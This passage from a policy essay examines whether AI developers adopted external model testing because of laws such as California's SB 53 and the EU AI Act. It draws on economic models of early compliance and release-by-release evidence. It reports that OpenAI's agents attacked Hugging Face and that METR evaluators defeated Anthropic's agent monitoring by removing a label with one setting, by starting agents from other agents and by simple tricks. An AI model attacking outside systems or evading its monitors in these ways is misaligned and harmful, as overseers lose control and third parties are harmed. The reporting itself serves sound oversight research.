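### Whether disclosure is enough

The attack on Hugging Face also revealed a gap in SB 53. The incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, and the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Under the Act, a loss of control is by itself a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that late amendments had narrowed several categories of incident to those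 that cause actual harm and had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener now calls the narrower law a mistake.

Critics' deeper objection is that nobody has to check what a company publishes. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without third-party verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. If Larkfield reports that outsiders tested its model thoroughly when they had only two days and limited access, the Attorney General may never find out unless an employee or one of the testers speaks up. The group quotes the governor's experts, who wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that "transparency alone is insufficient" and cited the tobacco industry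 as an example of companies distorting what the public knew.

Current practice may also be too weak to be worth recording. Brundage and colleagues argue that even the best outside assessments of AI fall short of what is standard in more established industries. A law that only records what companies do now would have the same weakness.

Defenders of SB 53 reply that it is too early for detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in measures that don't work, but that waiting leaves society exposed. Disclosure produces evidence that legislators can use to write better rules later. The report also accepts that California will need stronger arrangements for evaluating models. One co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped to lead the governor's expert group and now works at Anthropic, so the report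 is partly a defence by the approach's designers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly told KQED that SB 1047's precise tests would have been too rigid and soon out of date.

This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but the critics want the law to require an independent check, and it can do that while leaving the method to the evaluator, much as the EU Code does. A better reason for delay is that few people are qualified to do the checking. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the audit clause that legislators removed from SB 53 would not have applied until 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow.

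Disclosures provide useful evidence only if they are detailed enough to compare, but SB 53 allows a company to describe its outside testing in one sentence. Anthropic raised a similar concern while endorsing the bill, saying that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards.

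## The view that companies comply early to shape the rules

According to the third view, companies let outsiders test their AI models early partly to influence what the law will require. If legislators copy a company's methods, that company will have little to change when the law arrives, while its rivals may have to do much more. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, for example, it was asking California to require practices that Anthropic already followed.

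Economists have studied early compliance since at least the 1990s, mostly in cases of pollution, and have built several mathematical models of it. In some models, a company complies early to prevent or weaken a law, while in others it does so to bring about a tougher one.

### Volunteering to avoid or weaken a law

In the simplest version of this view, a firm negotiates with its regulator. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator and a polluting firm that can agree on a voluntary cut in pollution. If they don't agree, the legislature may impose a cut by law. The firm should accept any agreement that costs it less than the law's expected cost, which is the cost of the law multiplied by the chance that it passes. If a law would cost the firm 10 and has an even chance of passing, the limit is 5. The regulator can also gain, because an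 agreement can be more flexible than a law and cheaper to administer. With a single firm, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists, and the firm generally concedes more as the law becomes more likely.

When several firms are involved, each would prefer the others to make the effort, which can prevent an agreement. However, Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that faces an emissions tax unless it meets a shared target, and found that some firms have a reason to take part even if others do not. Meta's refusal to sign the EU Code is therefore compatible with the idea that the other companies signed to avoid something worse.

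*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) adds the people who campaign for laws. Firms first decide how much pollution to cut, and consumers then decide whether to organise and lobby for more, which takes time and money. Firms only have to cut enough to make lobbying not worth the trouble. They can do nothing if organising is very hard for consumers. If it is very easy, satisfying consumers may cost the firms more than fighting them. Firms therefore cut pollution voluntarily when the threat of a law is serious but they can still afford to remove it.

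It seems natural that a likelier law would produce more voluntary effort, but Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, show that it can produce less. In their model, a law would require a cut in pollution of 0.5, and the cost of any cut is its square. Suppose that campaigners must spend 0.05 to get a bill proposed:

- If the bill would have a 15% chance of passing, the industry can deter the campaigners with a voluntary cut of 0.17. This is cheaper than risking the law, so the industry volunteers.
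- At 50%, deterring them would take a cut of 0.4, at a cost of 0.16. The expected cost of the law is only 0.125, so the industry does nothing and takes its chances.
- At 90%, the industry volunteers again. It has to cut 0.44, but otherwise it would almost certainly have to cut 0.5.

An AI company that wanted to prevent a law might do less external testing as the bill gained support, then more once the bill was nearly certain to pass.

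Early action can also weaken a rule that is certain to come. *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) studies two firms that sell products of different quality while the government prepares a minimum quality standard. According to an earlier version, *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, such a standard normally leads both firms to improve their products, and consumers benefit. But the products also become more alike, so the firms compete harder on price and their profits fall.

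The result changes if the high-quality firm can commit itself to a level of quality before the government acts. A tough standard can then improve only the other firm's product, so the government has less to gain from one and sets a weaker standard, which leaves society worse off. Lutz and colleagues therefore warn that a long delay between a legislature's decision to regulate and the actual rule is dangerous. The EU's AI Act had such a delay, since its duties for general-purpose models applied a year after it entered into force. In that time, a leading developer could have settled on two weeks of outside testing with limited access, which was more than the law then required, and planned its releases around it. The AI Office might then have hesitated to ask for more.

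### Volunteering to bring about a tougher law

A company may also want a strict law if the law hurts its rivals more. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) shows when this would lead a company to comply early.

Two firms can each use a dirty technology or a cleaner, more expensive one. One of them can run the clean technology more cheaply than the other, perhaps because it holds a patent. The government would like to require the clean technology if it is cheap enough, but only the firms know what it costs, and the government starts out too pessimistic to act. The efficient firm can try to persuade the government by adopting the clean technology at its own expense. Telling the government that the technology is cheap wouldn't be enough, because the firm would gain from the rule either way and so would say the same if the technology were expensive. If the government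 is persuaded and requires everyone to follow, both firms' costs end up higher than they were at the start, but the rival's rise more.

The strategy works only if later profits matter enough to repay the early loss. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the efficient firm already dominates a market, and the rule would keep a new competitor out. The firm's choice depends on the weight of profits after the rule relative to profits before it. If the weight is below 0.73, the firm never volunteers to comply early. Between 0.73 and 3.71, it volunteers only when the clean technology is cheap, so the government learns whether it is. Above 3.71, the rule is so valuable to the firm that it may volunteer even when the technology is expensive. The government then can't be sure from early compliance that the technology is cheap, and it may impose a rule that does more harm than good.

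Denicolò gives two real examples. In 1992 California introduced petrol rules that the oil industry's association strongly opposed, but Arco, the largest firm, supported them. Arco had developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s and asked the regulator to base the rules on it. The industry became more concentrated after the rules took effect. In the mid-1980s DuPont broke with other producers of chlorofluorocarbons and lobbied for tighter limits on these chemicals, for which it had patented substitutes. These examples show that companies sometimes behave this way, but not how often, because they were chosen because they fit the theory.

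*A signaling motive for self-regulation in the shadow of coercion* (Heyes, 2005) reaches the opposite conclusion about which firms volunteer. In its model, firms with high potential compliance costs regulate themselves to show the regulator what kind of firm they are and secure lenient treatment if a law comes. Their performance may then get worse once the law is in place. The volunteer in Denicolò's model instead wants a tougher rule for every firm.

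A firm that can comply cheaply may also have a reason to hide it. Lyon and Maxwell (2014), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Flexibility*, point out that regulators often have discretion over how strictly they enforce a law against each firm. A firm that does a lot voluntarily makes a law less likely but reveals that its compliance costs are low. Maxwell, in *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, notes that this can make the firm a target for strict enforcement, so it may prefer to do only as much as everyone else. The European Commission has tried to create the opposite incentive by promising simpler supervision to companies that sign its Code.

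### When the regulator watches first

A company's conduct can influence a legal requirement only if the regulator sees that conduct before deciding what to require. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) analyses this using the legal distinction between rules and standards. A rule specifies in advance what everyone must do, whereas a standard begins as a general duty, such as taking due care, and the regulator decides what that duty requires after seeing what companies have done.

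When an industry has many small firms, a regulator can benefit from waiting to set requirements. In one of the paper's examples, a precaution benefits society by 0.5 and costs a firm either 0.1 or 1. Every possible share of low-cost firms is equally likely, so the expected cost per firm is 0.55, which is more than the benefit. A regulator that must fix a rule in advance does best not to require the precaution, and society gains nothing. Under a standard, the regulator decides later, after the low-cost firms have taken the precaution and the others haven't. It can then count the low-cost firms and require the precaution only if there are enough of them. Some firms guess wrong and must pay 0.05 to change course, but society still gains 0.076 on average.

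This way of learning fails when there is one large firm. The firm knows that the regulator will base the requirement on the firm's behavior, so it has a reason to do little, whatever its true costs. If changing course later is expensive, the regulator may decide that forcing the change isn't worth it. In the paper's basic model, the regulator can never tell from a firm's initial behavior whether its costs are low or high. A rule fixed in advance avoids the problem because the firm can't influence it.

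This differs from Denicolò's result because the single firm has no rival to burden and only wants the requirement to be easy to meet. Kleit, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, describes a related problem with rules that require heavy investment before they take effect. If a firm doesn't invest in time, enforcing the rule can become very costly to society.

A large AI developer that wanted an undemanding rule might therefore do less outside testing. It could keep its release schedule too tight for four weeks of external evaluation, then tell the regulator that requiring it would be disruptive. So the idea that companies try to shape rules through their conduct predicts early compliance only if the company expects to gain from having its own practice copied or from higher costs for its rivals, or hopes that a small voluntary effort will prevent a stricter rule.

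Much of the EU's law on testing consists of standards in this sense. The AI Act requires "state-of-the-art" evaluation, and the Code uses words such as "adequate", whose meaning depends partly on what companies do. California's requirement that companies summarise the role of outside evaluators is closer to a rule, although the law doesn't specify how much detail to include.

Early conduct can also affect how closely a regulator later watches a company. Bose (1995), in *Anticipatory Compliance and Effective Regulatory Activity*, tries to explain why firms often obey the law even when inspections are rare. In Bose's model, the regulator steps up enforcement when it sees more violations, so firms comply to avoid stricter enforcement. Even an AI Office with few staff could have this effect if it can see which companies are not complying.

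### What influence is worth to one company

Suppose a testing rule is certain to come and will cost Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, $10 million to obey, or only $6 million if the rule copies Larkfield's own way of testing. If Larkfield waits, there is a 0.2 chance that the drafters happen to write the rule that way. If Larkfield starts testing early, at a cost of $3 million, the drafters can see its method working, and the chance rises to 0.7.

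If Larkfield waits, its expected cost is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 10, or $9.2 million. If it tests early, its influence lowers the expected cost of the rule by $2 million, to 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 10, or $7.2 million, but the early testing costs $3 million, which brings the total to $10.2 million. Larkfield should therefore test early only if doing so brings another benefit worth more than $1 million.

Higher costs for rivals could provide that benefit. Early testing raises the probability of a copied rule by only 0.5, so a copied rule would have to give Larkfield a competitive advantage worth more than $2 million. That advantage is hard to get because a rival that tests in the same way would also save $4 million under a copied rule, without having paid for the early tests. Larkfield would gain most from a method that nobody else uses, but regulators are presumably less willing to copy a method that only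 one company has tried.

The calculation also assumes that the rule is certain to be adopted. If the chance of adoption is two in three, the influence is worth only $1.33 million, and Larkfield needs a further benefit of at least $1.67 million. A company therefore has little reason to spend money on influencing a vague or distant proposal.

Larkfield might get the extra benefit in other ways. A large customer might insist on outside testing, or the testers might find a fault that would have been expensive after release. Larkfield would then have had a reason to test anyway, and its influence over the rule would cost little or nothing extra. An observer who saw early testing followed by a favourable rule could easily conclude that Larkfield had planned the outcome.

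### Evidence from other industries

*Follow the Pipeline* (Chang, Kalmenovitz and Lopez-Lira, 2023) is the largest study of how firms respond to proposed rules. It covers 41,000 proposals made across the US federal government since 1995. Only two-thirds became final rules, after two years on average. The researchers trained a machine-learning algorithm on the text of the rules and on companies' disclosures to identify which proposals mattered to which firms (described in a 2024 version that covers 43,000 proposals). They could then compare firms that had many relevant proposals pending with firms that had few.

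Firms with more relevant proposed rules pending spent more on lobbying, held more cash and cut capital investment. Their overheads rose and their profits fell. The effects came mainly from proposals that were likely to become final, and small or financially constrained firms responded most. This is good evidence that firms react to rules long before the rules apply to them. But firms can prepare for a rule by building up cash and cutting investment without complying with it early. The leading AI developers are also mostly large companies, which might respond less than the average firm.

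Hendricks, Neilson and colleagues (2023), in *Anticipatory Effects around Proposed Regulation*, studied how banks responded as authorities discussed, adopted and implemented Basel III, the international capital rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Before the rules were final, the affected banks first lobbied against them and made strategic changes to their financial reporting, then changed their business models as well. These changes reduced the banks' exposure to the rules, so some of what looks like early compliance may have been an attempt to reduce how much the rules would require of them. The study also suggests measuring firms' reactions from when a rule is announced, since they may already have reacted by the time it is adopted.

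Companies sometimes respond to an expected rule by avoiding it. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, found that sales of freight trucks jumped just before new US emission standards took effect and fell afterwards, because buyers wanted the cheaper trucks built to the old standards. AI companies had a similar opportunity in Europe, where they have two more years to comply for models released before 2 August 2025.

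Other evidence links the threat of a law to real improvements. Maxwell and colleagues studied seventeen toxic chemicals that US law did not then restrict, and found that total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. They used membership of conservation groups in each state as a measure of how likely a law was. States with more members had lower releases, even after the study corrected for the possibility that pollution drives people to join. But companies also had to start disclosing their releases in 1987, and Maxwell and colleagues interpret disclosure as having strengthened the threat of regulation. The case therefore supports both the idea that disclosure laws such as SB 53 can change behaviour and the idea that firms act to avoid stricter laws.

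Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether voluntary action actually reduces the demand for laws, using experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. They first asked people how strongly they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then described a voluntary scheme and asked again. They varied whether the scheme required containers to have 70% or 30% recycled content, and whether all companies or only half of them took part.

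Malhotra (2019) reports simulations in which supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when all companies joined a weak scheme, and 4% when all joined a demanding one. Demanding schemes that only some companies joined made little difference, so how many companies joined mattered more than how demanding the scheme was. The simulations rest on answers to hypothetical questions about the environment, and people might respond differently to the risk of an AI-assisted attack. Still, the results suggest that an AI company gains little political protection from testing thoroughly on its own, and would gain more by persuading all its rivals to make modest commitments.

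Companies can also influence rules by supplying evidence. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019), a study of US health and safety standards, finds that companies use scientific information strategically to obtain favourable rules, sometimes including stricter standards for their own products. An AI company that has worked with outside testers can show the results and methods to the people who draft the rules, even if it began testing for another reason.

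### How well the models fit AI testing

Several of the models' assumptions hold for AI testing. The industry has few leading companies, so each one's conduct can affect what a regulator considers normal practice. Regulators also know much less than the companies about what testing involves, especially when the contracts are private. And because testing methods are unsettled, regulators often have to look at existing practice before deciding what to require.

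Other assumptions fit AI less well. Both Denicolò and Kotowski and colleagues assume that the regulator knows how much harm it wants to prevent and is unsure only about the cost of preventing it. With AI, governments are at least as unsure about the harm as about the cost, and outside testing can change their view of it. A factory that cuts its emissions gives campaigners less to complain about, but a developer that allows outside testing may strengthen the case for a law if the testers find a dangerous ability. A company that only wanted to prevent regulation might therefore prefer a form of self-regulation that produced less evidence.

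External testing also commits a company less than the early actions in these papers do. Lutz and colleagues assume that the leading firm can't easily change its product after the rule arrives, and Maxwell and colleagues treat voluntary pollution cuts as binding. An AI company can end a testing contract before its next release, so a regulator has less reason to treat the company's current practice as fixed.

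It is also harder for AI companies to raise rivals' costs than in the petrol case. Several leading developers already use outside testers, so a rule requiring outside testing would mainly burden the few that don't. The state laws place most of their duties only on large developers, so they are a poor way to keep small competitors out. Most of the models of early compliance include only one government, whereas an AI company that softened a rule in New York could still face a stricter one in Europe.

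### What each model predicts

The models make different predictions about which companies act first and what happens to the law afterwards. The table applies them to outside testing.

| Model | Who acts early | Effect on the rules | What would be visible in AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segerson and Miceli | Firms facing a credible threat | An agreement replaces the law | Companies promise more testing as a law becomes likelier |
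| Maxwell and colleagues | The industry as a whole | Campaigners don't pursue a law | Promises to test come before a campaign gets going, and no bill follows |
| Lutz and colleagues | The firm with the best practice | A weaker minimum | The final rule asks for less than regulators would otherwise have chosen |
| Denicolò | Firms that can comply cheaply | A tougher rule for everyone | Early testers lobby for compulsory testing, and their rivals oppose it |
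| Heyes | Firms with high compliance costs | Lenient treatment for volunteers | Early testers do less once the law applies |
| Kotowski and colleagues | Possibly no large firm, if changing course later is costly | An easier requirement | Large developers hold back while the requirement is open, then test more once it is fixed |

Some of these patterns would be hard to distinguish from those expected under the other two views. If a law closely matches what a leading company already does, the company may have influenced it, or legislators may have copied a practice they thought sensible. Determining which happened would require evidence of what the drafters would have written without the company's influence. Earlier drafts and companies' submissions to consultations can provide some of this evidence, particularly where companies with different testing practices asked for different wording.

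## Whether external testing increased before it was required

If companies test because binding rules are coming, external testing should have grown as August 2026 approached, especially at companies that signed the Code. Their tests should also have become more like the ones the Code describes, with about four weeks of testing for most risks.

If external testing became company practice before the law addressed it, legal dates would have little effect on when companies test. Companies would have started before they knew what any law would say about outside testers, and increased testing when they had reasons other than the law. If companies test early to influence the rules, they would test most while the wording is still undecided and regulators are watching.

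### Tests by release

No published count of external tests seems to cover every major release since 2023. Developers describe external evaluations in their system cards, but the detail varies and some don't say who did the testing. Brundage and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind often mentions third-party assessment without naming the organisations involved.

The table lists releases for which a source records who tested the model, how long they had, or that the developer published no model or system card. The source for GPT-4 is OpenAI's system card. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) surveys published evaluation reports to see what access testers had received. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety frameworks of 12 companies.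 METR keeps a dated list of its publications. This selection favours companies that document their testing, so the table can show that a practice existed at a certain date but not how common it was.

| Model | Date | Outside testers before release | Time they had | Stage of the EU rules | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team became METR | Not recorded | AI Act still a proposal | OpenAI |
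| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | US and UK government institutes | Not recorded | In force, duties not yet applicable | Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | Yes, names not recorded | About a week | In force, duties not yet applicable | Charnock and colleagues |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Unknown, no card at release | Unknown | In force, duties not yet applicable | Stelling and colleagues |
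| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | Apollo Research and AISI | A week or less | Applicable, not yet enforceable | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | June 2026 | METR | Not recorded | Applicable, not yet enforceable | METR |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | METR | Not recorded | Enforceable | METR |

GPT-4 is the most informative entry because OpenAI let outsiders test it seven months before the US order and before anyone had started to draft the Code. OpenAI can't have been preparing for the Code's rule on outside testers, although it may have expected regulation of some kind.

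The later entries show that outside testing continued at each stage of the law, but they don't show a jump at any of the legal dates. Companies also didn't always report their tests as the EU duties approached. xAI had promised in its own framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card (another name for a system card) in the same month that the Commission published the Code. Meta has no entry because none of these sources records who, if anyone, tested its models before release.

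METR's list is the closest thing to a time series, though it covers only one evaluator. It includes two assessments of particular companies' work in 2025 and eight between January and early November 2026. Of those eight, four appeared in the seven months before the Commission could enforce the Act and four in the three months after, so the monthly rate more than doubled.

The list appears to show strong growth around a legal date, but it is incomplete. It leaves out a 2025 evaluation of an OpenAI model that Charnock and colleagues cite, an investigation that METR published in August 2026, and the GPT-4 test. Some of the increase may simply reflect where METR posts its work.

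The kind of work also changed. Only two of the eight assessments in 2026 were pre-deployment evaluations, one of an OpenAI model and one of an Anthropic model. Four were reviews of Anthropic's risk reports on its own models and practices, and two were attempts to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor AI agents inside their companies. So METR's list shows more outside scrutiny, but not clearly more testing of models before release.

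### How much testers could do

A company can raise its number of external tests by giving several groups a few days each, so the time and access testers get also matter. Brundage and colleagues found that testers rarely got access more than a few weeks before launch. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently outsiders often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this argument, but its description agrees with the other evidence.

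The Code requires "appropriate" access without specifying what that means for a given model. It offers three possible standards: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level to match each one:

- **Level 1, for best practice.** Testers can send the model inputs and read its outputs, including its chain of thought. They can use a version without refusal training and switch off the filters around the model. They also get basic information about its training and the company's own results. The paper suggests this level for minor updates and low-risk models.
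- **Level 2, for the state of the art.** Testers can also see some of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and train it further on their own examples. This would suit a model with a large jump in ability.
- **Level 3, for more innovative methods.** Testers can examine and alter the model's internal computations and get detailed information about its training data. This would suit cases in which the decision to release depends on the test results.

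Higher levels of access make it harder to miss a dangerous ability. A tester who sees only a model's answers may not be able to tell whether it lacks an ability or isn't showing it, while a tester who can train the model further may bring the ability out. But more access gives testers more information that could help a competitor or an attacker if it leaked.

All three levels include at least 20 business days of testing. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, too short for even the lowest level. According to the paper, testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or repeat tests that went wrong, so they tend to find only obvious problems.

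The two Claude releases also allow a before-and-after comparison. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 about two months before the EU duties began to apply and Sonnet 4.5 about two months after. By then it had signed the Code, yet its testers had no more time than before. This counts against the idea that the approaching rules quickly made tests longer. However, the comparison covers only one company and two models, and Sonnet 4.5 may have qualified for the Code's exception for models similar to earlier ones. The AI Office was also still treating signatories' incomplete compliance as good faith.

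Outside testers' access to models doesn't seem to have deepened steadily as the law approached. Charnock and colleagues do note that testers in some recent evaluations had more time and could see the model's chain of thought, which would fit a response to the Code. But their examples of companies offering Level 2 access to a model, such as further training and next-word probabilities, date from 2022 and 2023. No outside evaluator had yet piloted Level 3 access on a closed model, meaning one whose weights the company keeps to itself.

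The levels are the paper's own interpretation of the Code, and companies may give more access than they disclose. The comparison with "best practice" is also somewhat circular, because the Code describes best practice partly as what model providers accept. If every leading developer allowed a week for testing, they could argue that a week was normal. That would suit a company trying to shape the rules, but the Code's example of 20 business days makes the argument harder to win.

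### What companies promised

Companies' safety frameworks show how much of this testing they were willing to promise. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group SaferAI, scored each framework against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scores 25% on a criterion that it addresses with limited information and 50% on one that it addresses moderately well. Firm commitments score higher than statements that a company "may" do something.

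Anthropic (50%) and OpenAI (25%) scored highest on letting third parties replicate the companies' evaluations of a model's abilities, but both kept the right to decide whether to allow this. No company scored above 25% on letting outsiders help design or check its evaluation methods. All 12 companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

Some newer frameworks still let the company decide whether to use external testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the 2026 frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which both provide for external evaluations "as appropriate". In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises to work with third parties when available and feasible.

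Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies promised rather than what they did, so low scores don't prove that companies did little testing. Anthropic had let outsiders test several models by then. But the scores show that companies had not turned their testing into firm commitments, even as laws began to require frameworks.

The scores also allow a rough comparison between companies that signed the Code and Meta, the most prominent company that refused. On commitments to independent external review, Anthropic scored 75% and OpenAI 50%. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which all signed at least the safety chapter, scored 10%, the same as Meta. Some of the frameworks, including the scored version of Anthropic's, predate the Code, so the scores are weak evidence of what signing changed. They do suggest that companies' willingness to sign did not depend on an earlier commitment to outside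 review.

Meta has also given outsiders unusual access. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR used the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Meta took part even though, unlike the other three companies, it had refused to sign the Code. But it still had to comply with the AI Act for any covered model it offered in Europe, and outside evaluation could have helped it show compliance. One large non-signatory is too small a comparison group to settle the question.

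### Evaluators inside the companies

Most outside testers have sent requests to a model from their own computers. This can show what the model does, but not whether the company would notice if the model misbehaved on the company's internal systems. In an embedded assessment, evaluators get much the same access to those systems, and to staff and documents, as an employee, and they usually work in the company's offices.

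METR carried out the first one at Anthropic and published the results in March 2026. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the monitoring that Anthropic applies to AI agents working inside the company. The monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The evaluator could remove that label by changing a single setting, and the monitoring system then ignored the activity. The system also missed agents that other agents had started, and simple tricks reliably fooled the monitoring models. Charnock and colleagues report that METR said the labelling flaw would have been very hard to find without knowing Anthropic's systems.

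The assessment was small and did not examine what happened after the monitoring flagged a problem. But it gave an outsider a kind of access that pre-deployment evaluations rarely provide, and no law required it. Anthropic could use METR's findings in the summaries of internal risk assessments that SB 53 requires, so the law may have had some influence, but Anthropic could also have written those summaries without an outside assessment.

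The next embedded assessment came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to analyse the attack, as described in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but they raised questions about the data and returned twice, spending six days on site in total.

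Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explain that OpenAI chose the period they could examine and excluded its own investigation and planned repairs. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. The investigators received some 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and thought, far more than they could read, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis, although these were often unreliable. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data.

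OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited the published report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues said that OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also admitted that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement during drafting and editing. A company that can refuse access next time may therefore influence a report even if it removes nothing, although Wijk and colleagues stood by their findings.

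### From two assessments to a commitment

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI went further. Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic was unilaterally committing to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and he wanted every frontier company to do the same. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

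Amodei said the purpose was to verify whether companies were following their safety practices and any promises to slow down development. In the essay, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), he compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. This explanation concerns trust between companies rather than a legal deadline. His call for every company to accept the same check also fits the view that a company may act early and then press its rivals to follow. But he asked companies for a commitment, and a company could want that without trying to influence a law.

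Governments still played a part. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. They made this pledge to a government, but no statute required it.

By 15 October, Anthropic had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR was to publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. A week later, METR reported that one of its staff and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses.

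OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. If Mowshowitz is right, OpenAI kept its promise to the government but weakened the one it had made on its own, which supports the view that government pressure matters even when no law applies.

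Evaluators also have doubts about the new arrangements. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators need full editorial control, that companies should use several evaluation organisations, and that no payment should depend on the findings. The terms of the summer investigation at OpenAI would not have met the condition on editorial control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the new arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

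Gyges goes further and argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and the two organisations are too close socially. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. These problems don't make METR's technical findings wrong, and it found serious flaws at Anthropic in March. But unlike a supervised bank, Anthropic can withdraw its examiner's access, and only a law or a binding contract could change that.

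### Separating the law from other causes

Outside scrutiny clearly increased in 2026, and much of it came before or beyond any legal requirement. But several other things changed at the same time:

- **The models became more capable.** A company that wouldn't have paid to test an older model for help with cyberattacks may have good reason to test a newer one.
- **Accidents showed that internal testing could itself be dangerous.** The attack by OpenAI's agents took place in July 2026, and outside investigators first arrived on 29 July, four days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The accident is the obvious explanation for their visit, but the closeness of the dates makes it hard to tell what caused the growth in the following months.
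- **Evaluators had more money.** METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. An evaluator with more staff can accept more invitations, even if companies are no keener to issue them.
- **Customers may have asked for more assurance.** A bank or hospital that relies on a model might insist on outside testing whatever the law says, but such contracts are rarely public.

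The accident explains the timing of the embedded assessments better than the law does. It came before the first embedded assessment at OpenAI and before the chief executives' pledges. Those pledges concern internal systems, where recent accidents had exposed weaknesses. But the accident can't explain METR's work at Anthropic in March or the pre-deployment evaluations that had been going on since 2023.

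Better records could show how much the law added to external testing. The most useful would be the date a company first approached an evaluator, since a report may appear months after the decision to test. Evaluators could publish how many requests they turned down for lack of staff, which would show whether growth in testing came from more demand or more capacity. System cards could state, for each risk, who tested the model, for how many days and with what access.

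With that information, one could compare how testing for different risks changed within the same company. Suppose that before signing the Code, Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, gave outsiders five days to test for cyberattacks, which the Code covers, and five days to test how often its model gives wrong legal advice, which we can assume the Code does not cover. After signing, it gives them 20 days for cyberattacks and ten for legal advice. If more capable models, more evaluators and more demanding customers affected both kinds of test equally, they would account for five of the 15 extra days on cyberattacks. The Code would account for as many as ten.

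That assumption would fail if an accident had made Larkfield more worried about cyberattacks in particular. The July 2026 accident involved a cyberattack, so the comparison would be most convincing for releases from the Code's publication in July 2025 through June 2026.

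## US testing after the 2023 reporting duty was revoked

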